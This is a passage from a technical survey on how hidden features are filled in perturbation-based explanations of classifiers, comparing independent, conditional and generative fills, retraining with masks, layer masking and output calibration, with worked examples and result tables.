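where the draw of X_H takes no account of x_S. With a conditional fill, it is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S],

which averages only over cases where the visible features have the values they have in this input. Matched noise is an independent fill that also breaks the links among the hidden features themselves.

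If an investigator drew the hidden features from their exact conditional distribution given the visible ones, and chose the masks without looking at the input, the padded inputs would have the same distribution as the data. None of the fills in the earlier examples with correlated features achieved this, because they ignored the visible features.

### Two thermometers, one of them unused

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* shows a drawback of making the fill depend on the visible features. In its example, two yes/no features always have the same value, and the model outputs the first one. With this conditional fill, SHAP gives both features equal credit, although the model ignores the second.

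The same thing happens when the correlation is imperfect. As an invented example, suppose a machine has two thermometers, and a classifier's score is the first thermometer's reading. Both readings are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.9, and today both readings are 2.

| Visible readings | Score with independent fill | Score with conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
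| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 2 | 2 |
| Second only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP score of the first** | **2** | **1.1** |
| **SHAP score of the second** | **0** | **0.9** |

When only the second thermometer's reading is visible, the conditional fill for the first is estimated from it and averages 1.8. The second thermometer receives attribution for making that estimate possible.

Occlusion with a conditional fill goes wrong differently, by understating the importance of the thermometer the classifier uses. Hiding that thermometer lowers the score by 2 with an independent fill but by only 0.2 with a conditional one, because the conditional fill estimates the hidden value from the other thermometer. Hiding the unused thermometer does not change the score with either fill.

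The independent fill, however, usually produces pairs of readings that rarely occur together. When the second thermometer shows 2, the first should be near 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Only about 17 per cent of matched noise draws fall within two standard deviations of that value. This is harmless in the example because the score is linear, but a flexible network may give strange outputs for the other 83 per cent.

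### Fills drawn from neighbouring pixels

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made conditional fills practical for photographs. They reasoned that a pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours, and in much the same way everywhere in a picture, so a model of small patches is enough. To hide a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, they drew new values from a Gaussian that took into account a surrounding rim two pixels wide. They averaged the class probability over ten draws and scored the patch by

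log₂ odds(original) − log₂ odds(average over the fills),

where the odds are p / (1 − p). A score of 1 means that hiding the patch halves the odds.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also filled the gap with patches from the same position in other photographs. In pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, this independent fill gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, while the conditional fill concentrated the map on the object. They consider the conditional map better because predictable pixels are redundant, but the thermometers show that a classifier can rely entirely on a predictable feature.

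Explaining one picture took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) lists two further limitations: a small patch leaves out the context of the whole picture, and a Gaussian models natural images poorly.

This Gaussian generated the fill in the ptarmigan example, where replacing background lowered the score more than replacing part of the bird. Yi and colleagues swapped it for PatchSampler, a neural network that generates an 8-by-8 patch to fit the 24-by-24 area around it. The deletion score of the ptarmigan map improved from 0.007 to 0.002. A fill that takes the surroundings into account evidently also needs a good enough model of the pixels.

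### Generated pictures

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combines a generative fill with a learned mask. Its method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of staying visible. It repeatedly draws masks, fills the hidden pixels and adjusts the probabilities to find the smallest visible region that preserves the class score. The masks contain only zeros and ones because the generator's input must specify which pixels are given. One explanation takes about a minute.

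They tried six fills on ResNet and 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with two tests. In the localisation test, they drew the smallest box around the marked pixels and counted an error if it did not overlap well enough with a box that a person had drawn around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped the picture to the box around the marked pixels, enlarged the crop to full size and calculated

ln(share of the picture inside the box) − ln(class probability for the crop),

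counting any share below 0.05 as 0.05. Lower is better in both tests.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours with Gaussian noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of surrounding visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

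The last two fills come from neural networks trained to complete pictures. The GAN did best on the saliency metric and worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps mark only the few pixels the classifier needs, so they cover too little of the object to match a hand-drawn box. The localisation test is also weak evidence, because a fixed box in the middle of every picture had an error of 46.9 per cent, almost as low as the best fill's.

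The saliency metric is more convincing because the crop contains only real pixels. The 0.75 gap between the GAN and the random colours means the GAN's boxes were typically about half the size for the same class probability.

A small region may be an incomplete explanation. If a generator can rebuild a goose from its head, keeping only the head will preserve the classifier's score, even if the classifier also used the body in the original picture.

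The benefit depends on how the mask is found as well as on the fill. In a test on 1,000 images, replacing blur with the GAN improved FIDO's saliency metric from 0.763 to −0.092 (lower is better). The researchers also tried the same GAN with Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks, which required choosing a cut-off for which pixels counted as hidden. With the best cut-off, the metric was 0.535.

Yi and colleagues object that this GAN returns only one completion for each mask. The conditional average requires many different completions, because the visible pixels rarely determine the hidden ones.

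Generative fills also work outside photographs. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (Heiß, Levie and colleagues, 2020) kept the distortion measure of Macdonald and colleagues but replaced the noise with the output of a network that completes the frequency spectrum of a musical note. The resulting explanations suggested that an instrument classifier recognised one guitar by its sound between 30 and 60 hertz.

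The main practical drawback of making the fill depend on the visible features is that it takes longer. In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) looked for "anchors", sets of features that preserve a prediction with high probability when everything else varies. For handwritten digits, an explanation took about five seconds when they pasted in parts of other images. Their first GAN version took 35 minutes, and the fastest took just over a minute and a half.

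### Words from a language model

Text is well suited to conditional fills because language models learn to predict missing words. In a method they call input marginalisation, Kim and colleagues hide one word and use the language model BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is in that position. They then average the classifier's score over these words, weighted by their probabilities.

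In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with "not" lowers the positive score from 0.979 to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this candidate lowers the average score by 0.001. Dropping every candidate with a probability below 0.00001 reduced the full vocabulary of 30,522 entries to 791 on average and gave almost identical attributions.

| Test on film reviews | Zero fill | Input marginalisation |
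|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.528 | 0.497 |
| Average attribution of neutral words | 0.175 | 0.053 |
| Share of positive words among the ten highest-scoring | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The deletion test favours input marginalisation because both replace words with BERT's predictions. The other two tests compare attributions with people's judgements of which words carry sentiment, but a classifier may rely on different words.

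Kim and colleagues also tried two fills that don't depend on the visible words. Drawing words from the vocabulary with equal probability failed to give an accurate explanation, and drawing them by their frequency in the training data was only slightly better. Both fills use only real words, so the inaccuracy must come from combinations that make no sense.

When the researchers trained BERT further on film reviews, the attribution of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard the new scores as more reasonable, but this result is harder to interpret because the classifier had not changed. BERT had probably just become better at guessing these words, so hiding them removed less information.

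### Why explain a model with an independent fill?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that conditional fills measure the wrong thing. A classifier's inputs cause its output, and an experimenter measures the effect of a cause by setting its value and leaving everything else as it would normally be. Causal theory calls this an intervention, written do(X_S = x_S), and distinguishes it from an observation. If someone observes that the second thermometer shows 2, the first probably shows something similar, but typing 2 into the second input reveals nothing about the first.

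The paper therefore distinguishes between the true features of an object and the values that enter the program. An intervention affects only the values in the program, so

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_H)],

which is the independent average. This holds however the real features influence each other. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the independent one as an approximation. According to the paper, the approximation was right all along, and attempts to "improve" it by estimating the conditional average are a mistake.

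This argument only partly supports matched noise. The intervention preserves the dependencies among the hidden features, so copying their values together from one training example fits the argument better than drawing each value separately.

The paper's experiments add little to the argument. They use linear models and treat weight × (value − mean) as the correct attribution of a feature. An independent fill gives exactly this formula for a linear model, so it was certain to score best.

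### Putting the snow back

Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the case that makes Picard and colleagues distrust inpainting. It gives a husky a score of 0.95 on snow and 0.10 on grass (again, invented numbers). If the background is hidden and the dog left visible, an inpainting model that has learned that huskies usually stand in snow might paint snow 90 per cent of the time. The average score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. Because hiding the background lowers the score by only 0.085, the dog appears almost sufficient for the prediction, even though the prediction does not depend on the dog.

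If the investigator instead takes the background from random training pictures, 5 per cent of which contain snow, the average score is 0.14. The pictures may look pasted together, but the drop of 0.81 correctly shows that the classifier relies on the background, a flaw that the realistic background hides.

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, also warn that generated fills can resemble the original so closely that important features get no credit. They instead use "knockoffs", artificial values that should resemble the originals as little as possible but can be swapped with them without changing the distribution of the data.

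In tests by Popescu and colleagues on handwritten digits, knockoffs offered the best compromise between differing from the original and preserving the probability of the correct class. However, a high probability can also mean that the fill restored the evidence that masking removed, and they note that their knockoffs often looked like a typical example of the same digit.

Text prompts are another way to avoid the problem, because an investigator can tell the generator not to paint snow. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions, to test a network that detects seals in drone photographs. When they replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 photographs, the detector found nothing in 36, and its average confidence fell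 from 0.70 to 0.11. They then kept the seals but changed their surroundings to 15 new settings, including deserts, cities and offices. The detector missed the seals in only 6 per cent of these 660 pictures, so it apparently did not depend on ice in the way the husky classifier depends on snow.

The second experiment is an intervention with a realistic-looking fill. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues say that inpainting keeps pictures in-distribution, but a picture of a seal in an office is not typical of drone photographs from Glacier Bay.

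The generator was also unreliable. When asked to replace the seals with boats, it produced a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 pictures, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those. Two similar-looking replacements could give opposite results, with no detection in one and a detection at 0.45 confidence in the other.

They report that generating 50,000 pictures takes five days on one high-end processor, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, the earlier occlusion map, with 196 patches and 64 fills per patch, would take about 30 hours.

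### Two models that agree on real data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues for conditional fills. If two thermometers always agree, two models that differ only in which one they use give the same answer on every real input. An independent fill produces opposite explanations of the two models, and the difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur. A conditional fill gives both models the same explanation.

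The choice of fill matters when someone wants to hide what a model does. Researchers trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. With an independent fill, the new network's SHAP score for sex was zero. With a conditional fill, the explanations of the two networks were similar.

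An auditor looking for unequal treatment would want to see that result. But the conditional score does not show how the inequality arises, since a feature the classifier doesn't use can get credit because it is correlated with one it does use.

The paper's strongest example is a task with a known answer. In normal data points, all 20 features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In outliers, the first five features are close to one of these values and the rest are close to the other. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. With an independent fill, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this when the data contained very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Far fewer explanations failed with conditional fills.

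The errors arise because the fill itself creates outliers. If the visible features are close to 1 and the hidden ones are filled in from another data point, the filled values will be close to 0 about half the time, and the detector will report an outlier even when none of the visible features is unusual. Matched noise would probably do no better, because it would often fall in the empty range between 0 and 1, as it did for the temperature sensor on the machine that was either on or off.

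On real data, the conditional distribution has to be learned, and the result is only approximate. The researchers compared a generative fill with a network they trained to predict the classifier's score from the visible features, without sampling a fill. The table shows the average squared difference between each estimate and the classifier's score for the complete input.

| Dataset | Independent fill | Generative fill | Direct prediction |
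|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The exact conditional average minimises this error by definition, which puts the independent fill at a disadvantage, so the gap between the other two columns is more informative. For drug use, where the researchers could calculate the exact conditional average, its error was also 0.044. The generative fill removed only about half of the avoidable error, while direct prediction removed nearly all.

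### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model responds to. The researchers trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then set each applicant's features to their average values in order of their SHAP scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from an independent fill. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because scores from an independent fill measure exactly how much setting each feature to its average would lower the prediction.

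A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about which genes one particular model uses. One experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a type of regression that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than independent scores did, because they also gave credit to the genes left out. But results with independent scores also improved when the regression spread its weights over correlated genes, so changing the model can provide some of the benefit of a conditional fill.

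The researchers conclude that in most applications an explanation should be true to the model, because its purpose is usually to explain the model. This favours independent fills. But both of their examples use linear models, which behave as predictably on impossible combinations of features as on real ones.

In a deep network, an independent fill can also trigger responses such as ResNet-50's "crossword puzzle" predictions, which are true to the model but reveal little about how it classifies ordinary photographs. A conditional fill avoids many of these responses, but the explanation can then no longer separate what the network uses from what the visible features predict.

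*cc-Shapley* (2026) states in its full title that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context", which neither average provides by itself.

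## Can the classifier be adapted to padded inputs instead?

A better fill makes the padded input more like the data the classifier was trained on. One can also change the classifier, or the scores it returns, to handle hidden features better. Most of these changes require more than padding with matched noise does.

| Approach | What it requires | What the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched noise | Training data and the classifier's scores | The original classifier |
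| Retraining after each removal | Labelled training data and many training runs | New classifiers of the same design |
| Training once with random masks | Control over how the classifier is trained | The newly trained classifier |
| Surrogate network | Access to the classifier's hidden layers, and extra training | The surrogate |
| Masking inside every layer | The network's weights and code | The original weights, run differently |
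| Correcting the outputs | Scores for many complete and masked inputs | The original classifier plus a correction |

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on altered pictures as part of a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which compares attribution methods. It has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
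2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing the same share of pixels at random.

The new networks have seen flat colour throughout their training, so pictures containing it are no longer unfamiliar to them. Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks as most important should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels.

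The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 versions of attribution methods on three datasets, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) does not report ROAR results for ImageNet because the test would have needed too many runs.

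Three common methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, appeared to work without retraining, but after retraining they consistently did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did not help, but squaring its 15 noisy estimates before averaging them gave results far better than random.

The comparison with random removal is not entirely fair, because a mask from an attribution can contain a lot of information about the class, as Rong and colleagues found when they trained a network on masks alone, whereas a random mask contains none. With a flat fill, the retrained networks can easily detect where pixels are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that these positions give a retrained model extra cues. Some of the apparent failure of the gradient methods may therefore be due to class information in the masks. This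 is probably not the whole explanation, because the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, whose outlines should also reveal the class.

ROAR can also penalise a correct explanation. For the classifier that reads only the first of two closely correlated thermometers, a correct attribution ranks that thermometer highest. When the tester removes its readings, a new classifier learns to read the second thermometer and loses little accuracy. The attribution then looks poor, although it was right about the original classifier.

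Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They also test several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once all copies of a piece of information are gone. Testing several levels does not help with the thermometers, since a correct attribution would rank the unused one last.

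Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only evaluate large sets of explanations together. A doctor couldn't use it to check whether the explanation for one patient is accurate.

### Training once with random masks

Hase and colleagues instead train a classifier once on both complete and masked inputs. They add a masked copy of each text to its training batch. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and has the same label as the original.

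They first compared five ways of hiding tokens in normally trained models:

- instructing the network's attention layers to ignore the token
- replacing it with the special mask token that the model knows from its original training
- cutting it out, which shortens the text
- setting its embedding to zero
- replacing it with words predicted by a language model and averaging over them

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related language model, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding how two sentences relate. They then hid 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random. The attention method and the mask token preserved accuracy best. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero embeddings than with the mask token.

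Although predicted words are the most realistic fill, they were often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But the comparison put them at a disadvantage. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per text and took the majority answer. They used only one mask for predicted words because the method was so slow. When 80 per cent of the tokens are hidden each time, a single answer draws on only a fifth of the text, but the majority answer draws on most of it, because any given token has an 89 per cent chance of being visible in at least one of ten masks.

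Training on masked texts raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between fills, though predicted words were too slow to include in this part. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and by about 1.5 points at most.

The effect on explanations was larger. For the task with two sentences, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that preserved a prediction. Normally trained models were on average 1.5 points more confident when they saw only these words than when they saw the whole text, while models trained with masks were 15.4 points less confident. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, they searched the same way for words whose removal would destroy the prediction. Removing these words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in normally trained models and by 31.6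 points in models trained with masks.

Hase and colleagues think the normal models get better scores because a search can easily find strange inputs that push the models' confidence close to 0 or 1. The training may also have changed what the models rely on. A model often trained on inputs with only a few words may learn to use several clues instead of one, so removing any one clue would matter less.

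These experiments did not include noise, but the same training would work with it. If a time-series classifier were trained on randomly masked series padded with matched noise, such padding would be part of its training distribution. Because the masks are random, the classifier also couldn't learn to predict the class from their position.

### Is it still the same classifier?

If a researcher retrains a classifier only to explain it, the explanation describes the retrained version. Balasubramanian objects that such a model is "only a surrogate" for the original. This objection does not apply if the classifier people use was itself trained with masking from the start.

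*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa. RoBERTa is pretrained to predict masked words, but with only about 15 per cent of the words masked, and fine-tuning on a new task is likely to erase what it learned about the mask token. Madsen and colleagues prevent this by leaving half of each training batch unmasked and masking each text in the other half at its own rate, anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

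Masking half of the training texts did not reduce average accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Masking all of them lowered accuracy and often made training unstable.

When every word is hidden, only the length of the text remains. A classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models trained with masks reached this level, but normally trained models did worse.

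The masks in an explanation are not random, so they could still be unfamiliar to the network. Madsen and colleagues tested this by recording the network's internal activations on randomly masked texts and checking whether texts masked according to an explanation produced unusual activations. For models trained with masks, they almost never found a difference. This test can't prove that the inputs are in-distribution, but earlier studies that trained on masked inputs had not checked.

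They then hid words in order of importance and measured how far accuracy fell below its level with random masking. For two datasets, the table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better. A signed score distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

| Attribution | Film reviews (SST-2) | Reasoning questions (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
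| Gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Occlusion, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based methods are consistently the most accurate, because the model now handles masks properly. The results on film reviews support this, but Integrated Gradients did just as well on the reasoning questions. The signed scores also have an advantage in this test, since hiding only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong answer.

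Madsen and colleagues consider the test invalid for normally trained models, so they make no direct comparison with them. The results therefore don't show how much the new training improves occlusion.

The main limitation is that someone has to choose this training before the classifier goes into use, so it cannot help an outsider who wants to explain an existing system.

### A surrogate can cheat through the mask

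TimeX, the time-series method by Queen and colleagues, leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the surrogate, to imitate it. One part of TimeX produces a mask for each series, and the surrogate takes the masked series as input. The surrogate learns to match the original's predictions and to preserve the relations between series in the original's hidden layers. If the original represents two heartbeat recordings in nearly the same way, the surrogate should too, even though it receives only part of each one.

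Matching these internal representations makes the surrogate imitate the classifier more closely than matching the answers alone. But it requires access to the classifier's hidden layers, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a classifier through a web interface.

Training the mask and the surrogate together also permits signalling, in which the position of the mask tells the surrogate the answer. Suppose each series has a spike in the middle that points up in class A and down in class B. The network that produces the masks sees the whole series, so it can learn this rule:

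| Class | Spike | Readings the mask keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up | The first ten |
| B | Down | The last ten |

The surrogate's input never includes the spike. The surrogate only has to learn to predict class A when the beginning of the series is visible and class B when the end is visible. Its predictions then match the original classifier's perfectly, even though each explanation marks ten readings that are unrelated to the class.

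Matched noise does not prevent this. It is usually much rougher than real readings, so the surrogate can easily detect which end of the series is real. If relations between series must be preserved, the mask has to convey more than the class, which makes signalling harder but not impossible.

One check is to keep the marked readings, pad the rest with noise and send the series to the original classifier, which never learned the rule. In the example, the classifier would have no evidence about the spike, so its prediction would often change. But the noise could also have caused the change, so a failed check is not conclusive.

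TimeX probably does not rely heavily on signalling. Its masks agreed well with the known answers for FreqShapes, which would be hard to achieve if they marked arbitrary positions. Real data often has no known answers to compare with. TimeX++, the later method by Liu and colleagues, sends its series to the unchanged classifier, so the two cannot learn a shared code.

### Making a convolutional network skip the hidden pixels

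An investigator can exclude a hidden patch from a vision transformer's computation by dropping its token, as Jain and colleagues did. Layer masking, which Balasubramanian used to keep ResNet-50 accurate with half of a picture removed, does something similar for convolutional networks. It needs no training, but it changes how every layer runs.

At each convolutional layer, the program first sets all hidden positions to zero. The filters would respond to the sharp edge between the visible region and these zeros, as they do to a black patch, so the program fills a narrow strip along the edge with the average of the neighbouring visible values. It repeats this outwards until the strip is as wide as the layer's filter. For example, a hidden position whose visible neighbours are 4, 5 and 6 becomes 5. The layer then runs as usual.

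The program also passes the mask on to the next layer. A position in the layer's output counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position in the input. Near the end, ResNet-50 normally averages its activations over the whole picture, but layer masking averages them only over the visible positions.

Balasubramanian removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet pictures and measured accuracy as the share removed rose from 0% to 100%. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve. Grey is the dataset's average colour.

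| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing them at random did more damage than removing the most important parts of the picture first. Balasubramanian's explanation is that scattered patches resemble a maze or crossword, while the important patches usually form one block. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first does more damage, as expected, which is good evidence that the method removes much of the bias.

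Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations of 512 pictures. Painting the 20 highest-ranked patches grey reduced accuracy to 70 per cent for rankings based on black patches, 61 per cent for those based on grey patches and 33 per cent for those based on layer masking. This test should have favoured the rankings based on grey patches, so the result is more convincing than those of most deletion tests.

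Balasubramanian also tested whether the shape of a mask reveals the object under it. He covered each object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved them to the opposite corners of the picture. A black patch shaped like sunglasses can still look like sunglasses, but the rearranged pieces should not. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy of the fills when the mask had the object's shape and the highest when it was in pieces, so the network relied least on the shape with this method. The rearranged mask also uncovers part of the object, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but this applies equally to all the fills.

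A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with grey patches handled grey fill well but still seemed to use the mask's shape to recognize some classes, including sunglasses. Training on masked inputs can therefore make a classifier familiar with a fill even though the filled region still carries information about the class.

Layer masking requires the network's weights and a modified version of each type of layer. With both, an investigator can explain the network with its original weights, without a generative model or hundreds of noise draws. The experiments did not include matched noise, so they don't show how much of layer masking's improvement over grey fill a better fill could achieve.

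### Correcting the scores afterwards

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues developed for missingness bias, changes nothing inside the classifier. It takes the logits z for a masked input and converts them to

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b a list of constants. With four classes, this takes 20 numbers. In one of their illustrations, a masked brain scan starts with a 70 per cent probability of "healthy" and ends with a 60 per cent probability of "tumor". Adding 1.25 to the "tumor" logit is enough to produce this change.

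To fit W and b, they collect pairs of a complete input x and a masked version x′, and minimise

L(W, b) = E[CrossEntropy(R(f(x′)), Class(f(x)))].

Here f returns the logits, and Class(f(x)) is the classifier's own prediction for the complete input, so MCal needs no labels. Cross-entropy is small when the corrected scores give that prediction a high probability.

This loss is convex, which means that gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. For corrected logits u = Wz + b and target class c, the cross-entropy is

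−u_c + ln Σₖ exp(uₖ).

Its first term is linear in u and its second is convex. Since u is linear in W and b, the whole expression is convex in them, and so is its average over many inputs. Fitting took at most five seconds in one set of runs. The solution isn't unique, because adding the same constant to all the corrected logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With this target, the corrected classifier can still be uncertain when evidence is missing. Cross-entropy is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so MCal estimates how often the classifier would have chosen each class if it had seen the complete input. A conditional fill estimates something similar, but it can give credit to a feature the classifier ignores, such as an unused thermometer. A single MCal correction avoids this because hiding such a feature does not change the logits.

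The table shows the missingness bias that remained on eight medical datasets, measured by the KL divergence between the class frequencies for masked and complete inputs. Lower values mean less bias.

| Dataset | No correction | Replacement | Retraining | Changed architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
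| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

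MCal did best on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining left less than a tenth as much bias as MCal did. But MCal had the advantage of a separate correction for each masking rate (16 for images and ten for the other data), whereas Sridhar and colleagues retrained each model only once, with every feature having a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. A single MCal correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

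The replacement column provides little evidence about matched noise, because Sridhar and colleagues used mean fill for images and tables and deleted the words for text. They also describe the uncorrected models for tables as using mean fill, so it is unclear why the two columns differ on the tabular datasets. An investigator could easily fit MCal to noise-padded inputs and see whether the noise or the correction removes more of the bias.

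A low score in the table does not guarantee a good explanation, because the measure compares only overall class frequencies. Suppose a two-class classifier returns a single raw score s. MCal changes it to a·s + b, which keeps masked inputs in the same order by score if a is positive. An occlusion map hides the same amount each time, so its ranking of features doesn't change either. In this case, MCal can remove an average shift towards "healthy", but not an error that affects some patches more than others. With more classes, MCal has more logits to use. For example, a high "maze" logit could indicate that a picture's other logits are too low.

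On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the prediction better after the correction. Some improvement is expected because MCal is fitted to recover the original prediction from masked inputs. A random ranking might have improved too, and comparing its improvement with that of LIME and SHAP would show how much the explanations themselves got better. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal did not reduce the accuracy of the three models they checked.

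They call missingness bias a "superficial artifact" of the outputs because such a simple correction removes so much of it, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for every kind of model. The number of parameters in MCal also grows quickly with the number of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require about a million parameters, and MCal would overfit if it had too few examples.

### Confidence is a separate problem

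A classifier can choose the right class for a masked input and still be too confident. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. According to Sridhar and colleagues, the work closest to theirs is *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, a 2025 paper by Decker, Tresp and Buettner. That paper addresses poor calibration under perturbation, not a skew towards particular classes.

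Poor calibration can distort an attribution even if the predicted class never changes. Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent confident about complete heartbeat recordings and is right 95 per cent of the time. With one section hidden, it is still 95 per cent confident but is right only 70 per cent of the time. Occlusion gives the hidden section a score of zero, whereas calibrated confidence would give it 0.25.

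Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence, divides all the logits by the same positive number. This can change the classifier's confidence but not which logit is highest, so the predicted class stays the same. It therefore can't correct the bias that Sridhar and colleagues measure. When they tried it, the bias barely changed on seven of the eight datasets. On MedMCQA it rose from 0.189 to 0.781, which temperature scaling should not be able to cause, so that figure may be an error.
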